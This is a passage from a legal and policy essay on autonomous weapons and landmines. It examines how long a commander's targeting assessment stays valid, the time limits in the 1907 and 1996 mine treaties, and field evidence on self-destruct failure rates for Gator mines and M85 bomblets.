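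The answer also depends on what counts as one attack. In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik contrasts two extremes. If every shot is an attack that needs its own human judgement, nobody can lawfully use an autonomous weapon, but if everything after one activation is a single attack, one judgement can cover a great many strikes. The Asser Institute, an international law research centre in The Hague, gives an example from his work in which a commander has launched 13 attacks counting by shots or 8 counting by targets.

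Kwik would group strikes that are close together in time and place. Two mines that stop the same convoy within a minute would then probably belong to one attack. A strike on an army truck on Thursday and one on a refugee's truck a month later would not, even if the same order put both mines in the road. At some point between those two strikes, the commander's duty to verify or cancel would arise again, but in the example the engineers can no longer reach the road by then.

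### How long an assessment stays valid

The ICRC's October 2025 position paper (reissued in March 2026 with a summary and editorial changes) argues that the law requires context-specific human judgement. A machine may do technical tasks, such as matching a shape to a stored profile, but a person must decide whether the attack is lawful and remains accountable for that decision. Since nobody intervenes after activation, the person must make this assessment before activating the weapon. It must cover every possible strike, whoever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, and allow for all relevant changes that the user could reasonably foresee.

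For the ICRC, an assessment made at activation holds only if the target's legal status is likely to stay the same until the strike. How long that is depends on the target, so the ICRC sets no fixed number of days. A soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight. A civilian truck that an army has requisitioned is a military objective only while it carries soldiers, and the assessment is out of date once it stops doing so. A warship remains a military objective for much longer. The risk of a change that invalidates the assessment also grows with the size of the area, the length of the operation and the pace of events.

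One of the ICRC's examples resembles the road case. A weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over carries a high risk of hitting similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. By this standard the engineers' plan fails on Monday, even though they are right about Monday's traffic. They cannot know when refugees will come, but they can foresee that civilians will use the road once the fighting moves on, while the mine is still active.

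Open-ended mines pose another problem for proportionality. Several states, including Britain and Germany, say that attackers may weigh the advantage of an attack as a whole instead of strike by strike. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as several loitering munitions sent against one air-defence system's radars, but insists that the whole must be "a finite event with defined limits". A mine that can stay active for decades has no such limits, so the advantage of stopping a convoy this week cannot count in favour of an explosion ten years from now.

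When armies choose targets for aircraft or artillery, they already accept that assessments expire. According to Sari, staff may approve a target days or weeks before the strike, but the British manual requires them to keep reviewing their lists. Its example is an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the formation moves elsewhere. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, an entry on an approved list is not enough without current intelligence. These rules work because the pilot's headquarters can still send a correction. Sari notes that, for weapons that act on their own, SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, left open how long an advance assessment stays valid after activation and whether somebody has to keep it up to date.

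### What the commander could reasonably expect

The opposing view is that the law judges commanders by what they could reasonably believe when they launched the attack. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that commanders necessarily decide on the information reasonably available to them at the relevant time. The drafting history that Sari cites supports this view. One ICRC draft said that planners "shall ensure" that their targets are military. The British delegate objected that this implied an unrealistic absolute duty, and Belgium wanted a duty to make an effort, rather than to achieve a result. The negotiators settled on "everything feasible". The appeals chamber in the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić reasoned similarly, asking whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was in military use.

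On this view the engineers may have acted lawfully. On Wednesday they had good reason to expect army trucks, and what happened a month later does not make that belief unreasonable. Without a rule like this, nobody could lawfully fire a long-range missile, because a bus could always turn into the street while the missile is in the air.

A reasonable expectation still needs evidence. The ICRC's 1973 commentary held that an attacker with no information about the existence or whereabouts of a military objective may not attack. In the *Strugar* case, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, it was not enough for the defence to assert that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. The engineers had such intelligence for the first week but nothing comparable for the second month.

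Military manuals also differ on how sure an attacker must be. Norway's requires that a target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. If the engineers had to decide afresh each week whether to arm a mine, the Norwegian test, applied to the next truck, would allow it in the second week, when eight in ten trucks on the road still belonged to the army, but not in the third, when only four in ten did. The ICRC would forbid it in both weeks, because it considers an attack indiscriminate if the user should expect civilian vehicles to trigger the weapon. The manuals deal with doubts about a particular person or object, though, and a mine is armed before anyone has seen the truck that will trigger it.

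The ICRC counts only changes that the user could reasonably foresee, and its opponents also rely on what was reasonable to expect, so the dispute is mostly about how long a period the expectation has to cover. The engineers did nothing wrong if they only had to be right about the days when they wanted to stop convoys, but they could not have justified arming the mine if they had to be right about every truck until it stopped working. Since the mine can kill throughout the longer period, the idea of reasonable expectation is no reason to prefer the shorter one.

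### When nobody can call the weapon back

Both views are harder to apply when no one can correct a mistake, as when a Harpy has lost contact with its crew. The munition compares the radar signals it picks up with a library of enemy systems, and breaks off the attack if the radar goes silent before impact. Sari concludes that people and machine share the work of verification. Before launch, the crew decides that enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets. After launch, the munition gathers the data, tests the match and selects one radar. The duty to verify therefore cannot be complete at activation, contrary to the ICRC's view.

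A radar moved from a hilltop to a schoolyard still sends out the same signal and is still a military objective, but attacking it may now be disproportionate. Sari argues that nobody can weigh civilian harm properly until the weapon has selected a specific target, and sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person who decides, which slows it down. It can make the assessment itself, which most experts think AI cannot yet do. Or it can break off whenever it detects civilians or civilian objects nearby, which makes it much less useful. A munition that senses only radar signals and has lost its communications link can do none of these things. If a reasonable expectation at launch is enough, the people who launched it complied with the law as long as they had no reason to expect a radar beside a school. The ICRC would have required them to choose an area and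 a time window in which that could not foreseeably happen.

For the mine on the road, even verification stops at activation. Sari himself distinguishes the Harpy, which searches for targets, from a mine, which stays in place until someone sets it off. The mine responds to weight, so it can't distinguish a loaded farm truck from an army truck that weighs about the same.

The duty to cancel can then fail in two ways. If nobody observes the road, it never becomes apparent that refugees are using it. If a surveillance drone photographs them, the army knows but cannot reach the mine. It can still broadcast a warning or give the mine's position to someone who can get there, and the duty to take all feasible precautions seems to require this. According to the ICRC, an army does not improve its legal position by failing to look, because the Protocol requires constant care for civilians, and attackers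 must keep collecting information during an attack as far as feasible.

For weapons like this, the ICRC places much of its emphasis on the choice of weapon. Using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with a different one. If a soldier with a switch could have watched the road during the week when convoys were expected, the law may have required the engineers to use a command-detonated charge. The ICRC holds that a weapon that does not allow people to intervene must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it. This alone does not satisfy the duty of precaution.

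This answer is stronger than an appeal to the commander's expectations, because the engineers knew on Monday that they might lose access to the road. They still chose a weapon they could not call back, so they cannot later treat the loss of access as bad luck. This answer does restrict soldiers, since a raiding party often cannot leave a man on the hillside and may have to give up the mine altogether. Under the other view, the party can lay the mine and leave, and the refugees bear the risk.

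Sari's argument also implies a limit on advance judgement. On Wednesday the engineers can only make one decision for all trucks, because they cannot assess a truck that will arrive in a month. That decision is good enough only if every truck that might foreseeably come is a lawful target. They still have to make it on Wednesday, because nobody will be there to make it later. As long as they can reach the road, they also have to revise it when the traffic changes.

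The law on naval mines avoids the question of when the attack takes place. In *Beyond Hague VIII*, Letts (2014) lists principles that go back to a 1907 treaty and to custom. A navy must keep some control over its mines or be able to make them safe if it loses control, and it must record where they are so that they can be cleared after the war. Lawyers dispute how far Additional Protocol I applies to these mines, since article 49 largely excludes fighting at sea that does not affect civilians on land. Letts argues that much of the Protocol's protection for civilians binds navies anyway as customary law. The older principle applies in either case, because it depends on whether the navy still has control. Applied to the road, it would have required the mine to become harmless once the engineers could no longer get back to it.

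## Do time limits built into the weapon work?

The idea that a mine should become harmless when its user loses control of it came out of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, when navies first laid mines on a large scale. The historian Richard Dunley writes in *Mines* that they were very effective against warships but also sank neutral merchant ships. Some broke loose and drifted down the coast of China among fishing boats and traders, into waters that nobody had chosen to mine. At the Second Hague Peace Conference in 1907, the delegation from China, which had been neutral in the war, reported that mines had so far killed between five and six hundred civilians.

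The British and American public wanted a ban, and Britain proposed one at the conference. Germany opposed it, as expected, and so did the United States, whose government had decided that such a cheap and flexible weapon was worth keeping. The delegates agreed on limits instead.

### The one-hour rule of 1907

Hague Convention VIII is a treaty on "automatic contact mines", which explode when a ship strikes them. Under the treaty, an unanchored mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its moorings.

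The hour starts when control ends. A crew that stays beside its drifting mines and can still recover them may keep them live all day, but once it sails away, the mines must disarm within an hour. A moored mine must disarm when it breaks loose, because it has then left the place somebody chose for it. In both cases the mine disarms itself, so the rule still protects fishermen if everyone who laid the mine has forgotten it or died.

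The treaty sets no firm time limit for moored mines that stay in place. The warring states only promise to "do their utmost" to make such mines harmless "within a limited time", which the treaty does not define. If they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zone, but only as soon as military needs permit. Other clauses are just as loose. Mining an enemy's coast is illegal only if the "sole object" is to stop merchant ships, so a navy that also hopes to hit a warship is within the law. States whose mines could not yet disarm themselves promised to convert them "as soon as possible", but set no deadline.

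Under another clause, the treaty binds its parties only if every country fighting in the war is a party. Russia took part in the conference but is not among the signatories listed in the American proclamation of the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). Russia fought in the First World War from the start, so the condition was not met when the war began. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article from the US Naval War College, concludes that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, though it has influenced customary law. The treaty also effectively excludes modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism or sound without touching it.

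Germany used mines from the start of the war in August 1914, with little regard for neutrals. The British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, had called the mine "a hellish device", but within weeks of the outbreak his Cabinet was discussing mines aimed specifically at neutral ships, and in October he ordered their use "on a Napoleonic scale". Dunley explains the failure mainly by how cheap and effective mines were. Every major navy also expected its enemies to use them and prepared to do the same, and a government could plausibly deny having laid a particular mine. The war years are poor evidence on whether a one-hour mechanism works, because the treaty did not strictly oblige anyone to fit one.

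### The 30-day and 120-day rules

Governments returned to built-in limits for land mines in the 1990s. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), or Amended Protocol II, sets its strictest limits on remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which armies fire from guns and rockets or drop from aircraft. Because nobody is there when these mines land, their users can map them only roughly and may never be able to remove them. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, so that at most one activated mine in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. Both periods start on the day the mine is in place, while the one-hour limit in the 1907 treaty starts when control of the mine is lost.

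In *Military Operations* (2002), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, quotes an Army manual on how American mines arm and self-destruct. At launch the mine receives a physical signal, such as spin, and an electronic one, which also starts the self-destruct clock. After a short delay that lets the mine come to rest and the aircraft get away, the mine tests its own circuits. About one in 200 fails and blows up immediately. The others stay active until someone sets them off or they self-destruct. The clock can be set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, but mines start to explode when 80% of that time has passed, so a four-hour mine may go off after 3 hours and 12 minutes.

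If the clock fails, the battery should still run down within 120 days, and the fuze cannot fire without power. This is called self-deactivation, and it happens without a blast but leaves the explosive in place. Self-destruction removes the explosive by detonating it, but nobody is there to check whether someone is standing next to it. A simple pressure mine like the one on the farmer's track has no battery or clock, so neither mechanism can stop it.

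The treaty's percentages are easier to judge as numbers of mines. Suppose an army scatters 10,000 mines, all of them activate, and nobody sets off or clears any.

| Time since landing | Destroyed | Still live | Dead, but still explosive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | None, if the clock is set for 30 days | Up to 10,000 | None |
| 30 days | At least 9,000 | Up to 1,000 | Any of the rest whose batteries have already run down |
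| 120 days | At least 9,000 | Up to 10 | 990, if 1,000 failed to self-destruct and 10 of them still work |

A deminer who arrives after 120 days may therefore find 1,000 mines, 10 of which can still explode when stepped on. She usually can't tell which ones, so she has to treat all 1,000 as live. Between day 30 and day 120, the treaty allows up to 1,000 live mines, and that is enough time for villagers to return and plough their fields.

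The last figure also assumes that clock and battery faults are unrelated. If 10% of the clocks fail and 1% of the batteries fail to run down, multiplying the two rates gives 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one mine in 1,000. If the same damage on landing stops the clock and keeps the battery from draining, more than 10 mines stay live. The treaty sets its limit for the two mechanisms in combination, so a designer has to allow for shared faults.

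A mine that met this standard would almost certainly not have harmed the farmer. By the end of the war, eight months later, the chance that it still worked would have been at most one in 1,000. The best argument for a timer is that it needs no map, surviving witness or clearance budget.

The 30-day and 120-day limits apply only to anti-personnel mines, so they would not have protected the refugees in the farm truck. The engineers had buried an anti-vehicle mine by hand, and the protocol requires no timer for those. An anti-vehicle mine that an army scatters from a distance needs a timer only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no maximum failure rate for it. The mine should stop working when it no longer serves its military purpose. No fuze can detect that moment, so somebody has to guess in advance how long the purpose will last and set the timer to match.

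The rule for anti-personnel mines is also less strict than its numbers make it appear. An army may lay long-lived mines by hand if it fences and guards them. The percentages cover only activated mines, so a mine that lands in a field and fails to arm does not count. The protocol requires mines to be designed and constructed to the standard, so a failure to meet it in the field is not in itself a breach. It prescribes no tests or inspections. Its parties report each year on matters that include the technical requirements, and consult one another if a problem comes up. To be 95% confident that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after the 120-day limit, a laboratory would have to leave about 3,000 mines for four months and find none working.

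States could also postpone the timer rules for up to nine years for mines they already had. The protocol entered into force on 3 December 1998, so this period ended in December 2007. According to the parties' declarations to the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, China used the deferral for both scattered and hand-laid mines, and Belarus used it for hand-laid ones. Hungary declined it and said it would destroy its entire stock of anti-personnel mines by the end of 2000. During the deferral, scattered mines needed only one of the two mechanisms. An army could lawfully scatter 10,000 mines that had a battery limit but no self-destruct clock. Even if every battery ran down on time, 10,000 explosive charges would remain on the ground.

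The United States came to rely heavily on timers. By 2002, about 15 million of its 18 million stockpiled mines could destroy themselves, and presidential policy confined its older M-14 and M-16 anti-personnel mines, which had no timer, to Korea. It was confident in this policy because the self-destructing mines had performed far better in tests than the treaty required.

### Twelve expected, 1,977 found

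The Pentagon told GAO that 99.99% of its self-destructing mines destroyed themselves on time, and that the battery backup was even more reliable. In 14 years of testing at a proving ground, none of almost 67,000 mines was left live. The largest American combat use of these mines was in the 1991 Gulf War, when the services reported using 117,634. Of these, 116,770 were Gators, small mines that aircraft scatter from cluster bombs. At the Pentagon's rate, about 12 of the 117,634 should have failed to self-destruct.

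After the war, the government of Kuwait hired an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield. CMS reported finding 1,977 American scatterable mines there. The table compares this count with the number of failures expected at various failure rates.

| Basis for the estimate | Share that fails to self-destruct | Expected failures among 117,634 mines |
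|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's claim | 0.01% | about 12 |
| Army field manual | 2–5% | about 2,350 to 5,900 |
| Limit in the 1996 protocol, if it covered all these mines | 10% | about 11,800 |

The Army's own manual contradicted the Pentagon's claim. One passage stated both that no mines should remain once the set time had passed and that 2–5% of them fail to self-destruct as intended. That failure rate fits the CMS count much better than the Pentagon's claim does. The count comes from only one sector, but it amounts to 1.7% of all the mines the services reported.

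In its reply to a draft of the GAO report, the Department of Defense (2002) called data from the company CMS unreliable. CMS had listed 746 duds (munitions that failed to explode) of one artillery-fired anti-tank mine, the RAAM, although American forces had fired only 432. The department also said that GAO had mixed up mines with other unexploded ordnance and that CMS had misidentified some of what it found.

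The RAAM figure is a serious error in somebody's records, but correcting it would not make the 99.99% claim true. Leaving out every artillery-fired mine still leaves 1,046 failed Gators, about 90 times the number expected. Some military experts suggested to GAO that American forces might have used many thousands more mines than they reported. But at a failure rate of one in 10,000, 1,977 failures would mean that American forces had used nearly 20 million mines. They had taken 2.2 million to the region, and the whole American stockpile worldwide was about 19 million.

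CMS could still have misidentified many of the Gators. But the Pentagon's own project manager for mines had visited the clearance work and judged the company's techniques and records thorough and accurate. The Pentagon later used the same data to estimate the cost of clearing a battlefield, and it gave GAO no count of its own. Nobody has explained why so many mines failed.

How dangerous they were is less certain. CMS treated the mines as hazardous, and former employees recalled what they took to be Gators exploding by themselves more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat. By then every battery should have been dead. These recollections are weak evidence about the 120-day limit, though, because nobody tested how many of the 1,977 could still fire when a person or vehicle came near. A mine that fails to fire as designed can also still be dangerous. In later Gator tests,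 one anti-tank mine did not explode when triggered, but did when somebody picked it up and shook it.

If the count is right, the American reliability figure is wrong by a factor of more than 100. The count also suggests that the timers removed most of the mines, since even several times as many failures would be a small part of 117,634. Without timers, nearly all the mines that nobody had triggered would have stayed live until somebody cleared them. CMS destroyed some 350,000 land mines in its sector, including mines from Iraqi stockpiles, and less than 1% of them were American. GAO's figures for American troops also suggest that most of the timers worked. Mines killed or injured 81 of them, and the services attributed none of these casualties to American mines, although they could not identify the device in many other cases.

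The Gulf War also revealed a problem that better clocks would not solve. People can rely on a four-hour limit only if they know when the mine landed and how its clock was set. According to one Army report, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and ground units then drove through minefields they knew nothing about. Some American commanders became reluctant to use mines anywhere their own side might have to cross. To allow for the uncertainty, bomb disposal teams wait 22 days, one and a half times the longest clock setting.

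### The M85 in Lebanon

The M85 is an Israeli bomblet, and artillery shells of the kind used in Lebanon carry 49 of them. The shell opens in the air, spin arms the bomblets, and each should explode when it hits the ground. If it does not, a second mechanism should destroy it after a short delay. Unlike a mine, a bomblet is designed to explode at once and remains a danger only if it fails. The M85's record matters for any rule that relies on self-destruction, because it was widely regarded as the best self-destructing bomblet available, and in 2007 several governments wanted to exempt such weapons from a planned ban on cluster munitions.

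The manufacturer and many of the armies that stocked the M85 put its failure rate below 1%. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed 0.74%. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) checked such figures against strike sites in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah. King was a former British bomb disposal officer, Dullum was the chief scientist of Norway's defence research institute, and Østern was an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid, the mine-clearing charity that published the study. They identified 19 M85 sites and examined six in detail. At the three where they could work out how many bomblets had fallen, the failure rates were 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. At the other three, they could establish only that the rate was well above 1%. They left out shells that had failed to open properly, and including these would have raised the rates.

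They acknowledge a weakness in their sample. They knew of the sites because people had found unexploded bomblets there, so they would not have heard of a strike that left none. This can explain only part of the gap. If the true failure rate were 1%, about 39% of shells would leave at least one dud, and those shells alone would average a failure rate of 2.6%, which is too low for this selection to explain a rate of 10% at three sites.

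The tests that produced the low failure rates barely tested self-destruction. In 2006 the Norwegian armed forces fired 9,408 M85 bomblets onto hard, flat gravel, and 104 of them, or 1.1%, failed to explode. Impact fuzes work well on such ground, so the self-destruct backup was seldom needed. It destroyed 26 bomblets and failed on 9 that had armed, about a quarter of the 35 that needed it. Without the backup, the overall failure rate would have been only slightly higher, at 1.4%. Those 35 bomblets are a small sample, but they are the only part of the trial that measures how well self-destruction works.

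The other 95 duds had never armed, and an unarmed M85 cannot destroy itself. In Lebanon, King and colleagues found bomblets whose fuzes had been crushed as they left the shell, and others that had apparently broken under too much spin or collided in the air. Such damage can disable the main fuze and the backup together. Multiplying their two small failure rates, as if the mechanisms were independent, therefore greatly underestimates the number of duds.

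In a February 2007 letter to an Australian Senate inquiry, the manufacturer, Israel Military Industries (IMI), defended the M85 by giving its "hazardous dud rate" as 0.06%, compared with 20–40% for older American bomblets. IMI's figure for the M85 counts only duds that have armed, while the figure for the American bomblets counts all duds. Roughly half the M85 duds in Lebanon had armed, so the rate there was about 5% even by IMI's measure.

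IMI also maintained that a safety mechanism kept people from arming a dud by accident. The Norwegian researchers tested this by running unarmed duds from their trial in cement mixers for up to half an hour, to imitate rough handling and transport. They expected nothing to happen, but 18 of the 93 M85s exploded. The 1996 protocol has a similar gap, because its percentages leave out mines that never activated. In American tests, about 5% of the anti-personnel Gators that survived landing failed to arm. In a drop of 10,000, the treaty would leave about 500 such mines uncounted. The cement mixer test can't be used to judge how dangerous they would be, because a Gator has a different fuze.

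Switzerland argued that its version of the M85 had technical improvements. King and colleagues answered that small design changes would not affect most causes of failure, which include soft ground, vegetation, ageing and mistakes by gun crews. They found that the M85 failed much less often than the American bomblets without self-destruction, but they could not say how much of the difference came from the self-destruct backup and how much from better manufacture.

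A low advertised failure rate can also affect the decision to fire. King and colleagues cite Human Rights Watch, which observed that the promise of few duds "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care with the M85. A failure rate of 0.74% would mean about 760 duds among the 102,802 bomblets they fired, but one military clearance expert's recollection of two to four per shell implies between 4,000 and 8,000. If a commander relies partly on a laboratory failure rate when deciding where to fire, any error in that rate carries over into his judgement of proportionality, and he has no way to notice it.

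The governments that banned cluster munitions in 2008 did not exempt bomblets merely because they could self-destruct, as Norwegian People's Aid notes. France withdrew its self-destructing "Ogre" shells from service in connection with signing the treaty, according to Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009). Lithuania, which has since left the convention, argued in 2024 that better safety and self-destruct mechanisms now reduce the danger to civilians. In response, Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) says that no new cluster munition on the market or in development meaningfully changes the findings on the M85. It offers no new field measurements to support this, but advocates of newer designs need such measurements more, because armies have relied on misleading laboratory figures before.

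### Would the 1996 protocol be a good model for autonomous weapons?

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often take the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines as their model. In *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a Yale Law Journal comment, Lewis (2015) prefers Amended Protocol II as a model. He assumes that the law of war should reduce suffering, and sets aside the objection that letting a machine kill is wrong in itself. On that basis, he argues that a complete ban would forbid too much, because some uses of autonomous weapons would not harm civilians, such as a robotic submarine in a remote stretch of sea.

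His second argument is that partial compliance with modest rules would protect more people than a strict treaty that the main users refuse to sign. The United States, China, Russia and India stayed out of the mine ban because they considered mines militarily necessary, but they joined the protocol and, he writes, have generally complied with it. He expects the same with autonomous weapons, which may be even more useful to armies.

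Lewis also thinks the two kinds of weapon are alike in ways that suit regulation. Neither needs further human input to kill, a commander sets limits for both beforehand, and the danger they pose depends on technical features that a treaty can specify. His proposed rules would be based on how well the weapon's sensors work, how many civilians are nearby, whether the enemy wears uniforms, and how far a human operator can supervise or override the machine. Such rules would give a commander in battle more definite guidance than a general duty to avoid excessive harm.

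Lewis is right that the protocol attracted states that the ban did not. It has more than 100 parties, including the four he names. His evidence for compliance is weaker. The book he cites finds high compliance by members of *both* mine treaties, so it does not favor the protocol over the ban. It also finds compliance only "according to the letter" of the requirements, and the letter of the protocol was easy to comply with, since China could observe it without meeting the 30-day limit while its deferral lasted.

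Russia has been a party to the protocol since 2005. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports extensive Russian use of anti-personnel mines in Ukraine, at a time when recorded use worldwide was the highest since 2011. A state can therefore be a party to the treaty Lewis recommends and still mine another country on a large scale. This does not prove that Russia broke the treaty, which allows such mines under certain conditions. But Lewis's case rests on the claim that regulation reduces suffering, so he would have to show that it changed what such states do. It would not be enough to answer that Russia would have ignored a ban as well, though that is probably true.

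He gives little attention to time. His list of factors includes the weather and the strength of the explosive, but no limit on how long a weapon may stay active. The omission follows from his view that autonomous weapons will mostly avoid the danger of mines, which can kill years after they are laid. He expects autonomous weapons to be "subject to tracking and remote deactivation by design".

A remote switch would be better than a timer in one respect, because an operator could turn the weapon off as soon as a ceasefire began. A mine with a 15-day timer would stay live for nearly two weeks after a ceasefire on the second day. American officers wanted a remote switch for mines after the Gulf War, for much the same reason. But a switch works only if the radio link holds, which it may not for a Harpy over enemy territory, and if somebody knows that the weapon is still active. Some Gator mines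 went unrecorded even though the pilots who scattered them had radios, and an army that keeps poor records of its mines may do the same with its drones.

The technical standards Lewis proposes would have the same problem as the M85. A treaty could require a sensor to mistake no more than 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones, and a manufacturer could show that its sensor met this limit on a test range with clean roads and familiar trucks. That would be weak evidence of how the sensor would perform in a muddy village full of refugees. Deminers could count the bomblets left on the ground and show that the official figure was wrong. Investigators would find it harder to count the civilian cars a drone had wrongly classified but not attacked, unless the army kept the sensor data and let them see it.

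The protocol's combination of a timer and a backup is therefore a better model than the standards Lewis takes from it, but the combination would also need changes. Failure rates would have to come from use in the field and include weapons that never armed. When the clock starts also matters. A loitering munition could follow the older rule for drifting mines and shut itself down within a fixed time after losing contact with its crew. The crew could keep it in the air while they were in contact, and would not need to reach it to shut it down if contact were lost.

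## Do limits on place and on type of target work?

A mine's timer protects people only once it runs out. Until then, the mine spares civilians only if they stay away from it or its trigger does not respond to them, as Moyes (2012) wrote for Article 36 in *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons*. Governments have tried to write both conditions into law.

### The perimeter rule

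*Amended Protocol II* (1996) allows an army to lay anti-personnel mines by hand without a timer if the mines are inside a marked perimeter. Soldiers must monitor the area, and a fence or other barrier must keep civilians out. The signs marking the perimeter must be durable and visible to anyone about to enter. Before leaving, the army must clear the mines or hand the area to another state's forces, which must accept the same duties.

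When a mine is fenced and guarded, a guard decides who may come near it, though the mine itself works as before. Unlike a pressure plate, a guard can recognise a farmer. The protocol relies so much on the guard that it allows one exception to the fence. A mine that stands on or above the ground and throws its fragments in one direction can go without a fence for up to 72 hours, but only if the unit that placed it stays right beside it and soldiers keep civilians away.

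The rule is weakest when an enemy attack drives an army away from its minefield, because the army may then stop guarding, fencing and clearing it if the attack has made these duties unfeasible. The protocol excuses the platoon that mined the track if it retreated under fire, but not if it moved to a new posting and left the mine live, although the farmer faces the same mine either way. Whoever captures the ground must maintain the protections or set up new ones "to the maximum extent feasible", but the new army may not know that there is a minefield, because its enemy has the map.

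Anti-vehicle mines need no perimeter. The engineers who mined the road had to consider fencing, signs and monitoring as possible precautions, but they did not have to put up a fence. They also had to take account of the mine's effect on civilians "for the duration of the minefield".

The duty to keep records covers every kind of mine. The army must record the minefield's position relative to at least two reference points, along with the number and type of mines, their fuzes and lifetime, when soldiers laid them, and any device that makes them dangerous to lift. Where feasible, the map should show each mine laid by hand. When the fighting ends, each side must give its records for areas it no longer controls to the other side and the UN. It may withhold them for security reasons as long as either side has troops in the other's territory, so during a long occupation a map can stay secret for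 years. Moyes counts records as a secondary safeguard, because they mainly help people clear the mines later.

### Where the guards stayed and where they left

The border between North and South Korea comes closest to the protocol's model. Since the armistice of 1953, two armies have kept a strip about four kilometres wide closed to almost everyone, with mines in and around it. Few civilians step on mines there because few can enter. But the soldiers are there because the two states never made peace, and they would probably be there without the mines. Korea therefore shows that a permanent garrison can keep civilians away from mines, but few minefields have one. The closure has also kept both countries from using the land normally for more than seventy years.

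Mines can move out of an area even when guards and fences keep people out of it. In 2010 floods carried North Korean mines in wooden cases into South Korea, where one killed a man who had picked it up. In August 2024 China warned residents that mines might have moved across the Yalu River, on its border with North Korea, according to Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025). Drifting mines also make minefield maps inaccurate, and deminers may rely on those maps.

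Elsewhere there were often no guards or maps. In November 2015, diplomats, soldiers and deminers met to compare experiences with anti-vehicle mines. The UN's disarmament and mine-clearance offices (UNODA and UNMAS) and a Geneva demining centre (GICHD) published the results in *Report of the informal meeting on Mines other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2016). In South Sudan, nobody had records of how many mines there were or where. A commercial bus hit one of them, and the explosion killed six people and wounded ten. Casualties in the country were fairly low only because it was so unsafe that people avoided travelling. The UN's clearance staff expected more deaths once security improved.

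This had already happened in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge mined roads, rural paths and forest routes that then went almost unused for years. As demand for farm products grew, farmers turned this land into fields and brought in ploughs and harvesters while the mines were still in the ground. From 2010 to 2014, anti-vehicle mines caused more than 57% of the country's landmine casualties.

Clearing mines also takes far more work without a map. On roads in Angola, the mine-clearing charity HALO Trust found an average of one anti-vehicle mine every 26 kilometres. Deminers have to search that whole distance for a mine that an accurate map would let them go straight to, and drivers have to treat the entire stretch as mined until the search is finished.

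The Khmer Rouge never tried to follow the perimeter rule, so these cases do not show that it fails when armies follow it. But Moyes, citing a 2004 study by the Geneva centre, writes that a breakdown of marking or monitoring was often a significant factor where anti-vehicle mines did serious harm. War damages fences and disrupts patrols, and people who need firewood or farmland may walk past a warning sign even if they understand it. According to the UNODA, UNMAS and GICHD report, marking and fencing are not enough unless somebody also monitors the minefield. A limit on place therefore needs continuous human work, often after the army that laid the mines no longer has a reason to do it.

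### What an anti-vehicle mine responds to

The other approach is to leave the mine unguarded but make it respond only to military targets. Anti-vehicle mines already have a crude target profile. Most respond to weight, while others respond to the magnetic disturbance of a large metal object or the noise of an engine. Government experts graded these triggers in a draft attached to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report on the Work in 2006 on Mines Other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2006).

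| Trigger | What sets off the mine | The draft's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trip wire or break wire | Something pulls or snaps the wire | Avoid, because a person can do it too |
| Tilt rod | Something pushes over an upright rod | Avoid if a person can do it too |
| Sound, heat or vibration sensor | Engine noise, a hot engine or shaking ground | Combine with another sensor |
| Magnetic sensor | A vehicle's metal disturbs the magnetic field | Can work alone |
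| Pressure plate | Weight, preferably spread over an area as large as a vehicle | Can work alone |

The grades measure only how easily a person on foot could set off the mine by accident. A pressure plate gets the best grade even though Moyes calls weight "a very poor proxy for military status". The passengers on the South Sudanese bus were victims of this weakness.

Even the protection for people on foot depends on how much force it takes to trigger the fuze. In a paper on fuze sensitivity, *О чувствительности взрывателей наземных мин, отличных от противопехотных* (2003), Russia told the experts that pressure fuzes with a threshold of 500 to 1,000 newtons have a fairly high safety margin. A 60-kilogram farmer standing still presses down with about 590 newtons, so she could set off a mine at the lower end of that range. Tilt rods are far more sensitive. Their threshold in the same paper is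 15 to 210 newtons, and 15 newtons is about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag of flour. Russia was willing to discuss limits on tilt rods, but said that such sensitive ones had become extremely rare.

A person can set off an anti-vehicle mine that has a sensitive fuze, so the mine works as an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC raised this problem in *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2006). Several governments concluded that the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines already covers such weapons, and Landmine Monitor's *Mines with Sensitive Fuzes and Sensitive AHD* (2006) lists Slovenia among them. Six other parties to the ban wanted to leave the matter to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but by the time of the *Statement on Article 2*, it was clear that the CCW would not settle it in the foreseeable future.

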